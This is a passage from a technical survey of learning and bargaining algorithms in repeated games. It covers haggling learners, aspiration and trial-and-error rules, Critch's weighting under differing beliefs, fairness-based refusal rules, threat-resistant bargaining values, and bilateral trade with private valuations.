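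Work on other learning algorithms suggests that the question matters. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) studies repeated route choice by Q-learners, which estimate from experience how good each action is. When designers can choose a parameter such as the learning rate, they lack an individual incentive to choose the setting that would be best for everyone. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) also has Q-learners with different settings play each other. For two of the starting policies, larger learning rates tend to benefit the opponent more. Neither paper studies hagglers, but in both, the choice of an algorithm's settings is itself strategic.

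An opponent can exploit a haggler without haggling itself. Suppose it follows a fixed schedule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating in 11 rounds out of 20 as long as the haggler keeps cooperating. If the haggler defects, the opponent defects enough times to make that unprofitable, then returns to the schedule. If the haggler's set includes a hypothesis that describes this offer, Proposition 1 ensures that a patient haggler gets about 1.1 per round. It can't get more against this opponent, so it ends up almost always cooperating, while the opponent gets 2.45. The haggler accepts this unequal split because of the same guarantee that protects it from getting less than a true hypothesis offers.

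*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a commitment of this kind, because the learner chooses first and its opponent then picks the best reply. It cites an auction in which a bidder using certain no-regret algorithms loses its entire gain to the auctioneer. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* objects more generally to agents that accept any Pareto-efficient bargain, because opponents who know their source code will offer them only the bargain that leaves them almost nothing. Efficiency is therefore too weak a goal for an agent that others can study in advance.

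Ambition doesn't always help, though. In the pub game, a player whose only hypothesis is ⊤ always goes to its preferred pub, because that guarantees it at least 1. A haggler with many hypotheses eventually joins it there, so the player with no ambition gets 3 and the haggler gets 2. This happens because the safest strategy in this game is also the most demanding one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving up means defecting, which ruins the deal for both players.

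### Coalitions

With three or more players, some can settle before the rest. As demands fall, a group can form a coalition once it can guarantee every member's demand whatever the outsiders do. Its members then keep to their pattern of play forever, and the remaining players have to do as well as they can given that pattern.

What a coalition can guarantee depends on how well outsiders can predict it. A haggler that wants to mix its actions does so by going through a fixed cycle, which outsiders can learn and match. Gabor therefore says that a coalition C can guarantee payoffs vᵢ if it has a distribution α_C over its members' joint actions such that

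E_α[rᵢ] ≥ vᵢ for every member i

under every distribution α over all players' actions that agrees with α_C about the members. Here rᵢ is player i's payoff. The outsiders may correlate their moves with the coalition's in any way they like. In matching pennies, a single player who shows heads half the time could guarantee 1/2 if the opponent's moves had to be independent. By this definition it guarantees 0, because the opponent may always mismatch. More sophisticated learners might hide their pattern with cryptography, but the haggling algorithm doesn't.

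In the cake-splitting game, each of three players names one of the other two. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two do, everybody gets 1/3. Every player starts by demanding 5/12 and keeps trying to find a partner until one pair settles on each other. The result is Pareto-efficient, since any change would hurt a member of the pair. But if each player is equally likely to be left out, its expected payoff before the game is 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, or about 0.28. Naming each other in a circle would give each player 1/3, so all three would prefer that beforehand, even though the algorithm always produces an efficient outcome.

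The outcome itself can also be inefficient. In another of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their demands, in that order, are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets 0. Otherwise nobody gets anything. All three begin by asking for 3 and get nothing. If their demands fall at similar speeds, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stay there, because their payoffs no longer depend on Charlie's demand. The payoffs are (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would be better for everybody. They would have reached (3, 3, 1) only if Charlie had come down to 1 while Alice and Bob still demanded 3.

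### Haggling equilibrium and the core

These considerations lead to a new solution concept, which Kosoy calls a haggling equilibrium. It consists of a division of the players into coalitions C₁, C₂ and so on, in the order in which they form, together with everyone's payoffs. Each coalition must meet two conditions, taking the patterns of the earlier coalitions as fixed:

1. The coalition can guarantee its members their payoffs, whatever the later players do.
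2. No group within the coalition, including the coalition as a whole, could guarantee all of its own members more.

For two players, this gives the conjecture's two cases. If they form a single coalition, no other pattern is better for both, and neither could secure more alone. If one player locks in alone, it gets the most it can secure, and the other then does as well as it can against that fixed pattern.

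In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on for all its members by acting on their own. If "guarantee" has the same meaning in both definitions, every outcome in the core is a haggling equilibrium in which all the players form one coalition. But a haggling equilibrium can lie outside the core, because its definition covers only groups within a coalition that has formed. Members of two different coalitions, or all the players together, might still be able to do better.

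In the game with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the outcome (2, 2, 0) is a haggling equilibrium. Alice and Bob can't guarantee themselves more than 2, and Charlie can't get anything once they have locked in. But (2, 2, 0) is not in the core, because all three together could get (3, 3, 1). If the players may alternate between outcomes, the core runs from (2, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 1). They get (2, 2, 2) by alternating between (3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). Hagglers whose demands fall at similar speeds end up outside the core.

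The core can also be empty. Suppose any two of three players can divide a cake of size 1 between themselves however they like. If Alice and Bob take 1/2 each, Charlie can offer Alice 0.6 and keep 0.4, and every other division is open to a similar counteroffer. But the half-and-half division is a haggling equilibrium, because Alice and Bob together can't both get more than 1/2. Haggling equilibria are stable in this game because the players stop searching once their current demands are met. Alice's hypothesis keeps coming true, so she never looks for Charlie's better offer.

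Kosoy notes that every two-player game has at least one Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium, and leaves open whether this holds for more players. Even if it does, the players may end up in a different haggling equilibrium.

### What remains unproved

Kosoy reviewed the proposal after its publication and disclosed that the post came out of Kosoy's own work and guidance. In the review, Kosoy called the argument for convergence "pretty informal" and wrote that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". Kosoy considered the ideas new and possibly important, but pointed to similar ones in earlier work on learners with falling aspirations. No proof or simulation of the two conjectures seems to have appeared by December 2026.

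Kosoy sees two ways to complete the theory. Researchers could make convergence to a haggling equilibrium a separate requirement and look for efficient algorithms that meet it, which corresponds to Economica, one of the five possible worlds. Or they could show that requirements for a solitary agent, such as low infra-Bayesian regret, imply this convergence, as in Harmonia. The second result would be much stronger, but low regret alone can't be enough, because two players who defect forever have low regret on ⊤ and on any cooperative hypothesis that the other's defections violate. A proof would need a further condition that makes players test ambitious hypotheses in a way that gives others a chance to respond. In haggling, passwords and the optimistic choice of hypothesis play this role.

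When both players haggle, allowing hypotheses with probabilities creates a problem that can't arise with sharp hypotheses. A statistical test will sometimes reject a true hypothesis, so two players who have reached an efficient cycle could leave it by accident.

Another gap concerns players who keep adding hypotheses as they play instead of fixing γ in advance. They would occasionally leave a good cycle to test an ambitious new hypothesis. Each test could refute the other players' hypotheses and use up some of their passwords. Gabor hopes the players would return to cooperation by the same mechanism, using longer passwords they had not considered before. For this to work, the interruptions would have to become rare enough that the average loss they cause goes to zero, and nobody has shown that they do.

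Haggling also relies on meeting the same players again. In a population game where players can see their current opponents' histories, two players who manage to cooperate are separated after one round, so they can't keep cooperating with each other. Gabor suggests hypotheses under which a growing share of the population cooperates, but does not work out how a player would test them or what would make the share grow.

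## Aspiration and trial-and-error learners that reach efficient outcomes

In a review of haggling, Kosoy pointed to earlier learners that also start with high demands and lower them when payoffs fall short. These learners have no hypotheses about the other players and react only to their own payoffs. This makes them simple enough that economists and computer scientists have proved that some of them reach efficient outcomes when every player uses the same rule.

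### Keeping an action while it pays enough

An aspiration learner has an aspiration α, which is the payoff it currently treats as good enough. If the last round paid at least α, the learner repeats its action, and otherwise it switches. It then moves its aspiration towards the payoff r that it received:

new α = λα + (1 − λ)r

The number λ is between 0 and 1, and the aspiration changes more slowly the closer λ is to 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and two such players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both start by defecting, with aspirations of 2.2 and 2.15.

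| Round | Move of both players | Payoff of each | Aspirations before the update | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 1 | 2.20 and 2.15 | Neither |
| 2 | Cooperate | 2 | 2.08 and 2.04 | Neither |
| 3 | Defect | 1 | 2.07 and 2.03 | Neither |
| 4 onward | Cooperate | 2 | 1.96 and 1.93, rising towards 2 | Both |

If the second player starts by cooperating instead, the first exploits it in every third round, and lasting cooperation begins only in round 21. With λ = 0.3 it never begins. A player who has just earned 0 lowers its aspiration so far that mutual defection satisfies it, but it doesn't satisfy the other player, who has just earned 3. The other player therefore tries cooperating and gets exploited in turn, and both average 1.25. Two players who start by defecting with aspirations of 1 or less are satisfied immediately and defect forever.

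Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, prove that two players of roughly this kind cooperate most of the time in the long run. Their players switch only with some probability, which depends on how far the payoff fell short of the aspiration. The theorem requires aspirations to change slowly enough and to undergo rare random shocks, called trembles. The paper also covers some coordination and common-interest games.

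With the simple switching rule, a tremble can move the players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Suppose both players defect with aspirations of 1, λ is 0.99, and the first player's aspiration jumps to 1.1. That player tries cooperation and gets 0, while the other gets 3 and raises its aspiration slightly above 1. The first player goes back to defection, but now both get 1, which is below their aspirations. Both switch to cooperation, get 2 and stay there.

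### More players and more actions

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extend the idea to N players who each divide M units between a common goal and a selfish one. If player i contributes uᵢ units, its payoff is

(average contribution − k uᵢ) / (M(1 − k))

with k between 1/N and 1. Contributing less always pays a player more, but everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes. A dissatisfied player now draws its next action at random from all M + 1 possibilities.

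In simulations with two players, k = 0.6 and starting aspirations between 1.5 and 2, the average payoff was close to 1 for small M and stayed fairly high as M rose to 20. In many of the failures, both players had settled for contributing almost everything. Larger groups did worse. With ten players and a moderate number of units, the average approached 0.5, the payoff expected from random contributions.

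Other learners cooperated less, and Q-learners usually ended up contributing nothing. Stimpson and Goodrich also analyzed players who forecast the others' contributions and respond to the forecast with some noise. In this game the forecast doesn't affect the choice, because contributing one unit less brings the same gain whatever the others do. Five such players with three units each average 0.5 if they choose completely at random, but only 0.012 if they respond almost optimally.

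Against opponents who never contribute, an aspiration learner should learn to contribute nothing as well. As its aspiration falls, there is a period in which only a contribution of zero would satisfy it. If it draws zero during this period, it has found the best response, and otherwise it may settle for a small contribution that the others exploit forever. Stimpson and Goodrich prove that the period lasts at least

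T = ln((M − 1)/M) / ln λ − 1

rounds, so the probability of success is at least 1 − (M/(M + 1))ᵀ. For M = 10, this is about 59% with λ = 0.99 and more than 99.99% with λ = 0.999. The price is speed, since the time to settle grows like 1/|ln λ|, which makes the second player ten times slower. Stimpson and Goodrich also report a matching theorem for players who all use the rule: if their starting aspirations are high and similar, some λ makes full cooperation as likely as one wants.

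The later paper *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) requires two properties of learners who see only their own payoffs. Security means that antagonistic opponents can't exploit the learner, and efficiency means that it reaches nearly Pareto-efficient outcomes with opponents who are inclined to cooperate. The 2003 rule isn't secure in every game. In matching pennies, a satisfied player repeats its move, so an opponent who knows the rule beats it in the next round. After that loss, the player draws its move at random and wins half the time. It averages 1/3 instead of the 1/2 it could secure.

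*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested a more elaborate algorithm, S++, with human partners. S++ uses aspirations to choose among whole strategies for the repeated game instead of single moves. A version that also exchanged simple messages with people cooperated with them about as well as they did with each other.

### Where aspirations come to rest

Gabor's second conjecture about haggling resembles a theorem about aspiration learners. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), two players keep their aspirations fixed over many plays of the game and then adjust them to the average payoff. If the players settle on one pair of actions, each gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The pair is also either Pareto-efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium, where neither player can hurt the other by deviating.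 In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet these conditions.

The theorem's converse is that every strict protected equilibrium is a resting point, which the players reach from a substantial range of starting aspirations. So these learners can end up in mutual defection, depending on their starting aspirations.

Napel (2002) studies two aspiration learners who must agree on how to divide a surplus. Disagreement becomes vanishingly rare in the long run, and equitable offers were prominent in the simulations. But a player gains by being slow to change its actions and aspirations, which parallels the advantage of conceding slowly. It also gains if its aspiration undergoes frequent, large shocks.

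### Content and discontent players

A second family of rules adds deliberate experiments. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) considers players who don't know the game and don't see anyone else's actions, like commuters whose routes affect each other's travel times. Each player remembers a benchmark action and the payoff they expect from it.

A content player repeats its benchmark action, but with a small probability ε it tries a different one and adopts it if the payoff is higher. If its payoff drops for two rounds in a row when it hasn't experimented, another player must have changed something, and it becomes discontent. (Two transitional moods, watchful and hopeful, cover the round in between.) A discontent player acts at random each round until it spontaneously settles on its current action.

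Young proves that if a game has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic actions and meets a condition called interdependence, the players spend nearly all their time in such equilibria when ε is small enough. At any other combination of actions, one player can find an improvement with a single experiment, while leaving an equilibrium for good takes at least two experiments in close succession. These equilibria can be inefficient, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players mostly defect.

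In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Pradelski and Young (2010) change the rule so that a discontent player is more likely to settle when its current payoff is high. The players then spend most of their time in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In one of their examples, two players get 40 each if both choose A and 50 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. A has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose A or B, and many evolutionary models select it, but under this rule both players choose B most of the time.

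If no deterministic equilibrium exists, the rule favors outcomes where the total payoff is high and no player can gain much by deviating. The trade-off between the two depends on how strongly payoffs affect the players' willingness to settle and to adopt the results of experiments.

### Efficiency without equilibrium

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an even simpler rule. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and there are n players with only two moods. A content player experiments with probability εᶜ, where c is greater than n. If its action or its payoff differs from the benchmark, it accepts the new action and payoff u as its benchmark with probability

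ε^(1 − u)

and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player acts at random and settles with the same probability. As ε approaches zero, the share of time in which the players maximize their total payoff approaches 1, again provided that the game is interdependent.

To see why, take a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1/2 each for mutual cooperation and 1/3 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the other player gets 0. Two discontent players settle on mutual cooperation with a probability of order ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/2) = ε. Each of the other three outcomes has a much smaller probability, of order ε^(4/3). Whichever outcome the players settle on, a single experiment by either one usually makes both discontent again. They therefore spend about ε^(−1/3) times as long in mutual cooperation as in any other outcome.

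Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium of a single round, and the players don't sustain it by threatening to punish each other. A player who experiments with defection gets 2/3 but accepts the new action only with probability ε^(1/3), and by then the other player is probably discontent. Marden and colleagues designed the rule for systems where one engineer programs every player, such as the turbines of a wind farm. The turbines disturb each other's wind in ways that engineers understand poorly. The total payoff is the farm's total power, so nobody has a reason to replace the rule with a more selfish one.

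A game is interdependent if, whatever the players are doing, every group that doesn't include all of them can change some outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. This lets discontent spread from one player to the rest. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition, but the basic stag hunt doesn't, because a hunter who hunts hare gets a payoff of 1 whatever the other does.

The exception matters because it makes the rule select hare for small ε. If both hunters are content with hare and one experiments, the other's payoff doesn't change, so it continues to hunt hare. The experimenter can't earn more by hunting stag alone, so it soon returns to hare. The pair would leave mutual hare hunting only if both hunters became discontent at about the same time, whereas one experiment is enough to break up a pair of stag hunters. If a hare hunter's payoff depended even slightly on the other's choice,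 the theorem would apply and the rule would select stag.

### How long the players have to wait

These theorems concern the limit as ε approaches zero, and small values of ε make the players very slow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Marden and colleagues use c = 2. With that value and ignoring constant factors, the times work out as follows:

| ε | Share of settled time in mutual cooperation | Average wait before two settled defectors first experiment |
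|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 500,000 rounds |
| 0.000001 | 97% | 500 billion rounds |

Players who start out discontent first settle after on the order of 1/ε rounds, or very roughly 1,000 with the larger ε. At that point they have about a 77% chance of settling on mutual cooperation, and they face the long wait only if they settle on something else.

Pradelski and Young's example with 40 and 50 is even slower. With their illustrative settling probabilities, the players spend about ε^(−0.02) times as long at B as at A, so spending ten times as long at B requires an ε of about 10⁻⁵⁰. If the settling probabilities depended on payoffs as steeply as their conditions permit, an ε of about 10⁻⁸ would be enough. Even then, the players would need on the order of 10¹⁶ rounds to get from A to B, because leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments.

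Pradelski and Young acknowledge that learners that ignore each other's payoffs can take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium or an efficient outcome as games grow, citing results by Sergiu Hart, Yishay Mansour and Yakov Babichenko. They leave open whether moderate rates of experimentation would work much faster in some games.

### Comparison with haggling

| | Aspiration learning | Marden and colleagues' rule | Haggling |
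|---|---|---|---|
| What a player must know | Its own actions and payoffs | Its own actions and payoffs | Its payoff for every combination of moves, everybody's past moves, and γ |
| Protection against arbitrary opponents | None in general, but it probably learns to defect against constant defectors | None | A patient player gets at least about the value of any true hypothesis it holds |
| Efficiency if everybody uses the rule | Proved for certain games, with slow updating and either trembles or high, similar starting aspirations | Proved in the limit for every interdependent game | Conjectured |
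| Speed | Settling time grows like 1/\|ln λ\| | Leaving a bad outcome can take on the order of 1/εᶜ rounds | Unknown, apart from a bound on how long hagglers take to refute each false hypothesis |

The missing protection in the third column is a serious weakness against a hostile opponent. Suppose an opponent in the scaled Prisoner's Dilemma defects as long as the learner is discontent. During this time the learner chooses at random and averages 1/6, while the opponent averages 1/2, the same as from mutual cooperation. When the learner eventually settles on defection, the opponent can recognize this from a long run of defections and cooperate for one round. This raises the learner's payoff, and the unexpected change probably makes it discontent again. The learner earns about half of the 1/3 that it could secure by always defecting. A haggler would avoid this loss in the long run, because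 its hypothesis ⊤ guarantees it 1/3.

The simpler learners also never find out why cooperation benefits them. But they have no hypotheses to lose, so early bad luck can't use up their chances to cooperate, as it can for hagglers.

The rules with efficiency theorems also affect how payoffs are divided between players. Maximizing the total payoff requires comparing the players' utilities, and Pradelski and Young note that a player whose payoffs are on a larger scale counts for more. In the pub game, the two friends' favorite pubs give the same total, so Marden and colleagues' rule favors neither. If all of one friend's payoffs are halved, which only changes the units, the rule selects the other friend's pub. A designer who can choose the scale therefore has a reason to inflate their player's payoffs.

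## Agreements between parties with different beliefs and ideas of fairness

Maximizing the parties' total payoff, or any other fixed weighted sum of their payoffs, works well if they agree on how likely each outcome is. If their priors differ, they may both prefer weights that depend on what happens. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves this for two parties who build a machine to act for both. The parties know each other's beliefs, and neither wants to revise its own further. A policy for the machine is Pareto-efficient if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off, where each party calculates its expected utility with its own beliefs.

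### Weights that depend on predictions

The machine can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Every efficient policy therefore maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation under the first party's beliefs and E₂ one under the second's. As with the role weights in the clone law, the weights determine which efficient outcome the parties get. We can split each expectation according to what the machine observes:

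E₁[U₁] = Σ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o]

What the machine does after observing o affects only the term for o. After that observation, it should therefore maximize

w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

Each party's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the observation. If the weights start equal and the parties gave the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the new weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1. A second observation with the same probabilities makes the ratio 16 to 1, and after five it is 1,024 to 1. If the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the result is the fixed weighted sum from John Harsanyi's theorem on combining utilities.

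In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Critch proves that any robot with fixed weights is worse than this bet for at least one of them. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, they would each expect 18 from the bet and would prefer to split the cake.

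Once the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing and would like to go back to the even split, so the arrangement works only if the parties can commit to it. Critch also notes that an efficient policy may give a party less than it could get without any agreement, and that parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities. He adds that if Alice knows Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she has reason to learn from his beliefs instead of betting against them.

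### Whether a bet is a real gain

Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet, but they can't both be right. The bet is better for Alice than an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and better for Bob only if that probability is below 1/3. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of the 20 from an even split.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that agreements people make because their beliefs differ deserve less respect than ordinary trade. When one person swaps a banana for another's apple, both gain because their tastes differ, and tastes can't be mistaken. But when two people bet on the price of oil because one gives a high price a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3, at least one of them has a wrong belief. The paper therefore says that one arrangement no-betting-Pareto dominates another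 if everybody affected prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

The condition allows some trades between people who disagree. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to invest the $1 million for half of the profit. By his estimate, he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average. Both would want this deal under any shared probability of success above 1/6, so it meets the condition. The bet on the cake doesn't, because no single probability of red is both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

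This is a standard for judging agreements from outside. It doesn't give Alice and Bob a reason to turn down the bet, which they would both still choose over an even split. Its usefulness also depends on what probabilities are. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the standard would be pointless if everyone could measure probabilities objectively, since the parties would then soon agree. It would be equally pointless if probabilities only described preferences, because then nobody's probabilities could be wrong.

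### Ambiguity and betting

Risk-averse Bayesians who start out with no risk will bet whenever they disagree about a probability, however slightly. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, find it puzzling that people bet so little in practice and suggest ambiguity aversion as an explanation. Their agents follow the maximin rule over credal sets, are also averse to ordinary risk, and divide a total that is the same in every state of the world. Under some technical conditions, these agents have no reason to bet if and only if their credal sets all share at least one probability distribution.

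For example, Alice and Bob each have 100, and they consider a small bet on the weather. Bob pays Alice x if it rains, and Alice pays Bob y if it stays dry. Alice thinks the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.3 and 0.6. Alice's worst case is a 0.5 probability of rain, in which her expected gain is 0.5x − 0.5y, so she needs x to be larger than y. Bob's worst case is a 0.6 probability of rain, in which his expected gain is 0.4y − 0.6x, so he needs y to be more than 1.5x. No bet satisfies both of them. If they were Bayesians who used the midpoints of their ranges, 0.65 and 0.45, they would both accept a bet of 10 at even odds.

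The overlap prevents betting because a bet only moves money from one party to the other. If both parties expected to gain under every distribution in their sets, they would both expect to gain under a distribution they share, which is impossible. If Bob's range is instead 0.3 to 0.4, the two ranges no longer overlap, and with x = 10 and y = 8, Alice expects to gain at least 1 and Bob at least 0.8. Billot and colleagues prove that such a bet always exists when the sets have no distribution in common. With three or more parties, all the sets must share a distribution to prevent betting, and overlap between each pair isn't enough.

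Parties whose sets of probabilities overlap therefore don't need an outside standard to avoid pure bets. If Alice gives red a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 and Bob gives it one between 0.1 and 0.5, the bet on the cake has a worst-case expected utility of only 15 for each of them, so they prefer to split the cake. Critch's rule for updating the weights doesn't carry over directly to these parties, because the worst-case distribution depends on the whole policy and the weighted sum no longer separates into one term per observation.

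Parties can still share a risk that affects their total, such as a bad harvest, under the theorem. The theorem also takes their credal sets as given. Learners whose sets shrink with experience, like Quaeghebeur and de Cooman's players, may start with sets that overlap a lot and lose that overlap if they learn from different data. They would then have a reason to bet with each other.

### Refusing unfair offers

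Even with the same beliefs, parties may disagree about who should get how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. In his example, two players get 8 each without an agreement and can get 12 each by cooperating fully, which the first player considers fair. The first player should reject a bargain that gives it 9 and the other 14. But it can accept one that gives it 10 and the other 11, because the other player would have done better with 12 each.

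A player who can only accept or reject an offer can get the same effect by randomizing. In a discussion of Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, Tom Shlomi gives an example in which a fair deal is worth 10 to each side, but the other side offers a deal worth 15 to itself and 4 to you. If you accept with a probability just under 2/3, the other side expects slightly less than 10, so it would have done better to make the fair offer. In general, if a fair deal is worth Y to the other side and its own proposal is worth Y′, you accept with a probability just under Y/Y′.

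The drawback is that some deals fall through. In this example, your expected payoff is about 2.67 instead of 4, and about a third of the time neither side gets anything. The loss is the same whether the other side honestly disagrees with you or is trying to exploit you. But small differences cause only small losses. If the other side asks for 11 instead of 10, you still accept about 91% of the time.

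The rule would also remove the advantage of conceding slowly in haggling. In the earlier example, a player who conceded at half the other's speed got 2.25 and left the other 1.5. If the disadvantaged player accepted this arrangement with a probability just under 0.8 and otherwise defected, the slower player would expect slightly less than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. Refusing this often would lower the disadvantaged player's expected payoff by only about 0.1. But the disadvantaged player would need to know the other's payoffs, and a haggler may know only its own.

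Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal. Each side names the division it considers fair, then receives the share the other side's division gives it. For example, if you propose 10 each and the other side proposes 12 for itself and 9 for you, you get 9 and it gets 10. Neither side can raise its own payoff by naming a greedier division. Critics pointed out that a side also loses nothing by being greedy, so it can freely harm the other side or threaten to. Yudkowsky's version adds a penalty, so that each step away from what you consider fair also slightly reduces the other side's payoff.

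All these rules take a notion of fairness as given, and they require some knowledge of the other side's utilities, which that side may misrepresent. If the other side has already committed to a different division, refusing its offers may only prevent a trade that both sides wanted. Refusal also does not deter a party that can get an equally good deal elsewhere.

### Nonexploited bargaining

*Cooperative Oracles* turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure for games. Each player has a "fair set" of strategy combinations in which it doesn't feel exploited, though it may be willing to exploit others. Whatever the other players do, the player must have at least one acceptable response, and its acceptable responses must form a convex set that doesn't change abruptly when the others change their strategies slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one combination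 of strategies is acceptable to everyone. The procedure picks a combination that is Pareto-efficient among the acceptable ones.

If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma feels exploited only when the other gets more, the acceptable combinations are those in which both cooperate with the same probability. Of these, only full cooperation is efficient, and it gives each player a payoff of 2.

Now let each player believe that it deserves 2.1 and the other 1.8, which they would get if it cooperated 90% of the time and the other always did. For every unit by which a player falls short of 2.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 1.8. These demands meet where both players get

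u = 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − u)

which gives about 1.77 for each. Armstrong's rule would give them 1.8 each, so the penalty costs each player about 0.03. Their disagreement about fairness costs them 0.2 each even without the penalty.

The procedure doesn't protect players who ask for too little. If one player considers any outcome in which it cooperates fair, and the other only objects to getting less than its partner, the first will certainly cooperate, but the second may do anything. All these outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily. The post suggests that agents with something like a reflective oracle would have fair sets of the required kind, but it doesn't describe how separate learners would arrive at the same choice.

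### Bargains that don't reward threats

The gain from an agreement depends on what happens without one, so players may try to make disagreement worse for each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Alex Appel under the name Diffractor, starts from the cooperative–competitive (CoCo) value, a solution for players who can pay each other. The players choose the outcome with the highest total payoff. They divide that total as if each had first played to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and they had then split the gain from cooperation equally.

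In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the CoCo value gives each player 2. If the first player also has a button that lowers its own payoff by almost nothing and the second player's by 6, it could win the competitive game by about 6. The CoCo value then gives the first player about 5 and the second about −1, even though nobody presses the button. Players can therefore gain by inventing ways to hurt others, and they gain more when the harm is greater.

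The CoCo value is the only value that satisfies a certain list of attractive conditions. Appel proposes dropping one of them, that having more options never hurts a player. An extra option can hurt a player in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car happens to have no steering wheel gets their way, but if somebody installed one, the other driver could demand that they swerve sometimes.

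Appel instead starts from a correlated equilibrium, where each player's fallback is a best response, and shares the gain from there. In the example, the first player wouldn't press the button if negotiations failed, because pressing it would lower their own payoff. Both players would defect, and the agreement again gives them 2 each. But many games have several correlated equilibria, and Appel has no principled way to choose between them. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group of them could get on its own.

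Appel's later proposal, the ROSE value, considers what each player could gain if it could move first and pay the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the first mover commits to defecting, the other's best reply without payment is to defect, and each gets 1. If the other cooperated instead, the total would rise from 2 to 3, so the first mover could pay the other 1 to cooperate and keep 2. The ROSE value gives each player half of the highest total, adjusted by half the difference between the amounts that the two players could keep in this way. Both could keep 2, so there is no adjustment and each gets 2. The button doesn't change this, because pressing it would reduce the total and the second player's fallback by the same amount.

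A conditional threat still works. Suppose the first player could defect in a way that harms the second player by 6 only if the second player also defects. The second player would then be willing to cooperate without payment. The first player could keep 3, and the ROSE value gives the first player 2.5 and the second player 1.5. Threatening a harm of 600 wouldn't get the first player any more, so there is at least no reason to keep escalating threats. In games without payments, the approach can also allow several solutions, and the players may disagree about which to use.

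### When valuations are private

So far the parties have mostly known each other's utilities. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a buyer and a seller, neither of whom knows how much the other values the object for sale. The paper shows that, in general, no procedure can guarantee that the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more, if both parties must be willing to take part and to report their valuations truthfully, and nobody subsidizes the trade.

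An example in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) shows why. Alice owns a rug that is worth either 0 or 8 to her and either 2 or 10 to Bob. All four combinations are equally likely. They should trade except when the rug is worth 8 to Alice and 2 to Bob. The price must always lie between their valuations.

Let p be the price when Alice values the rug at 0 and Bob values it at 10. If Alice values the rug at 0 but pretends to value it at 8, she sells only to the Bob who values it at 10, but she gets at least 8. If she tells the truth, she gets p from that Bob and at most 2 from the other. Since the two types of Bob are equally likely, she is honest only if p + 2 is at least 8, so p must be at least 6. By the same reasoning, a Bob who values the rug at 10 is honest only if p is at most 4, so no price meets both conditions.

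The best honest procedure sets p at 5 and makes the trade fail one time in six when the rug is worth 0 to Alice and 2 to Bob, or 8 to Alice and 10 to Bob. This reduces the average gain from 3.5 to about 3.33. As with Yudkowsky's rule, occasional failures remove the incentive to ask for too much, because a party who exaggerates gets a better price but trades less often.

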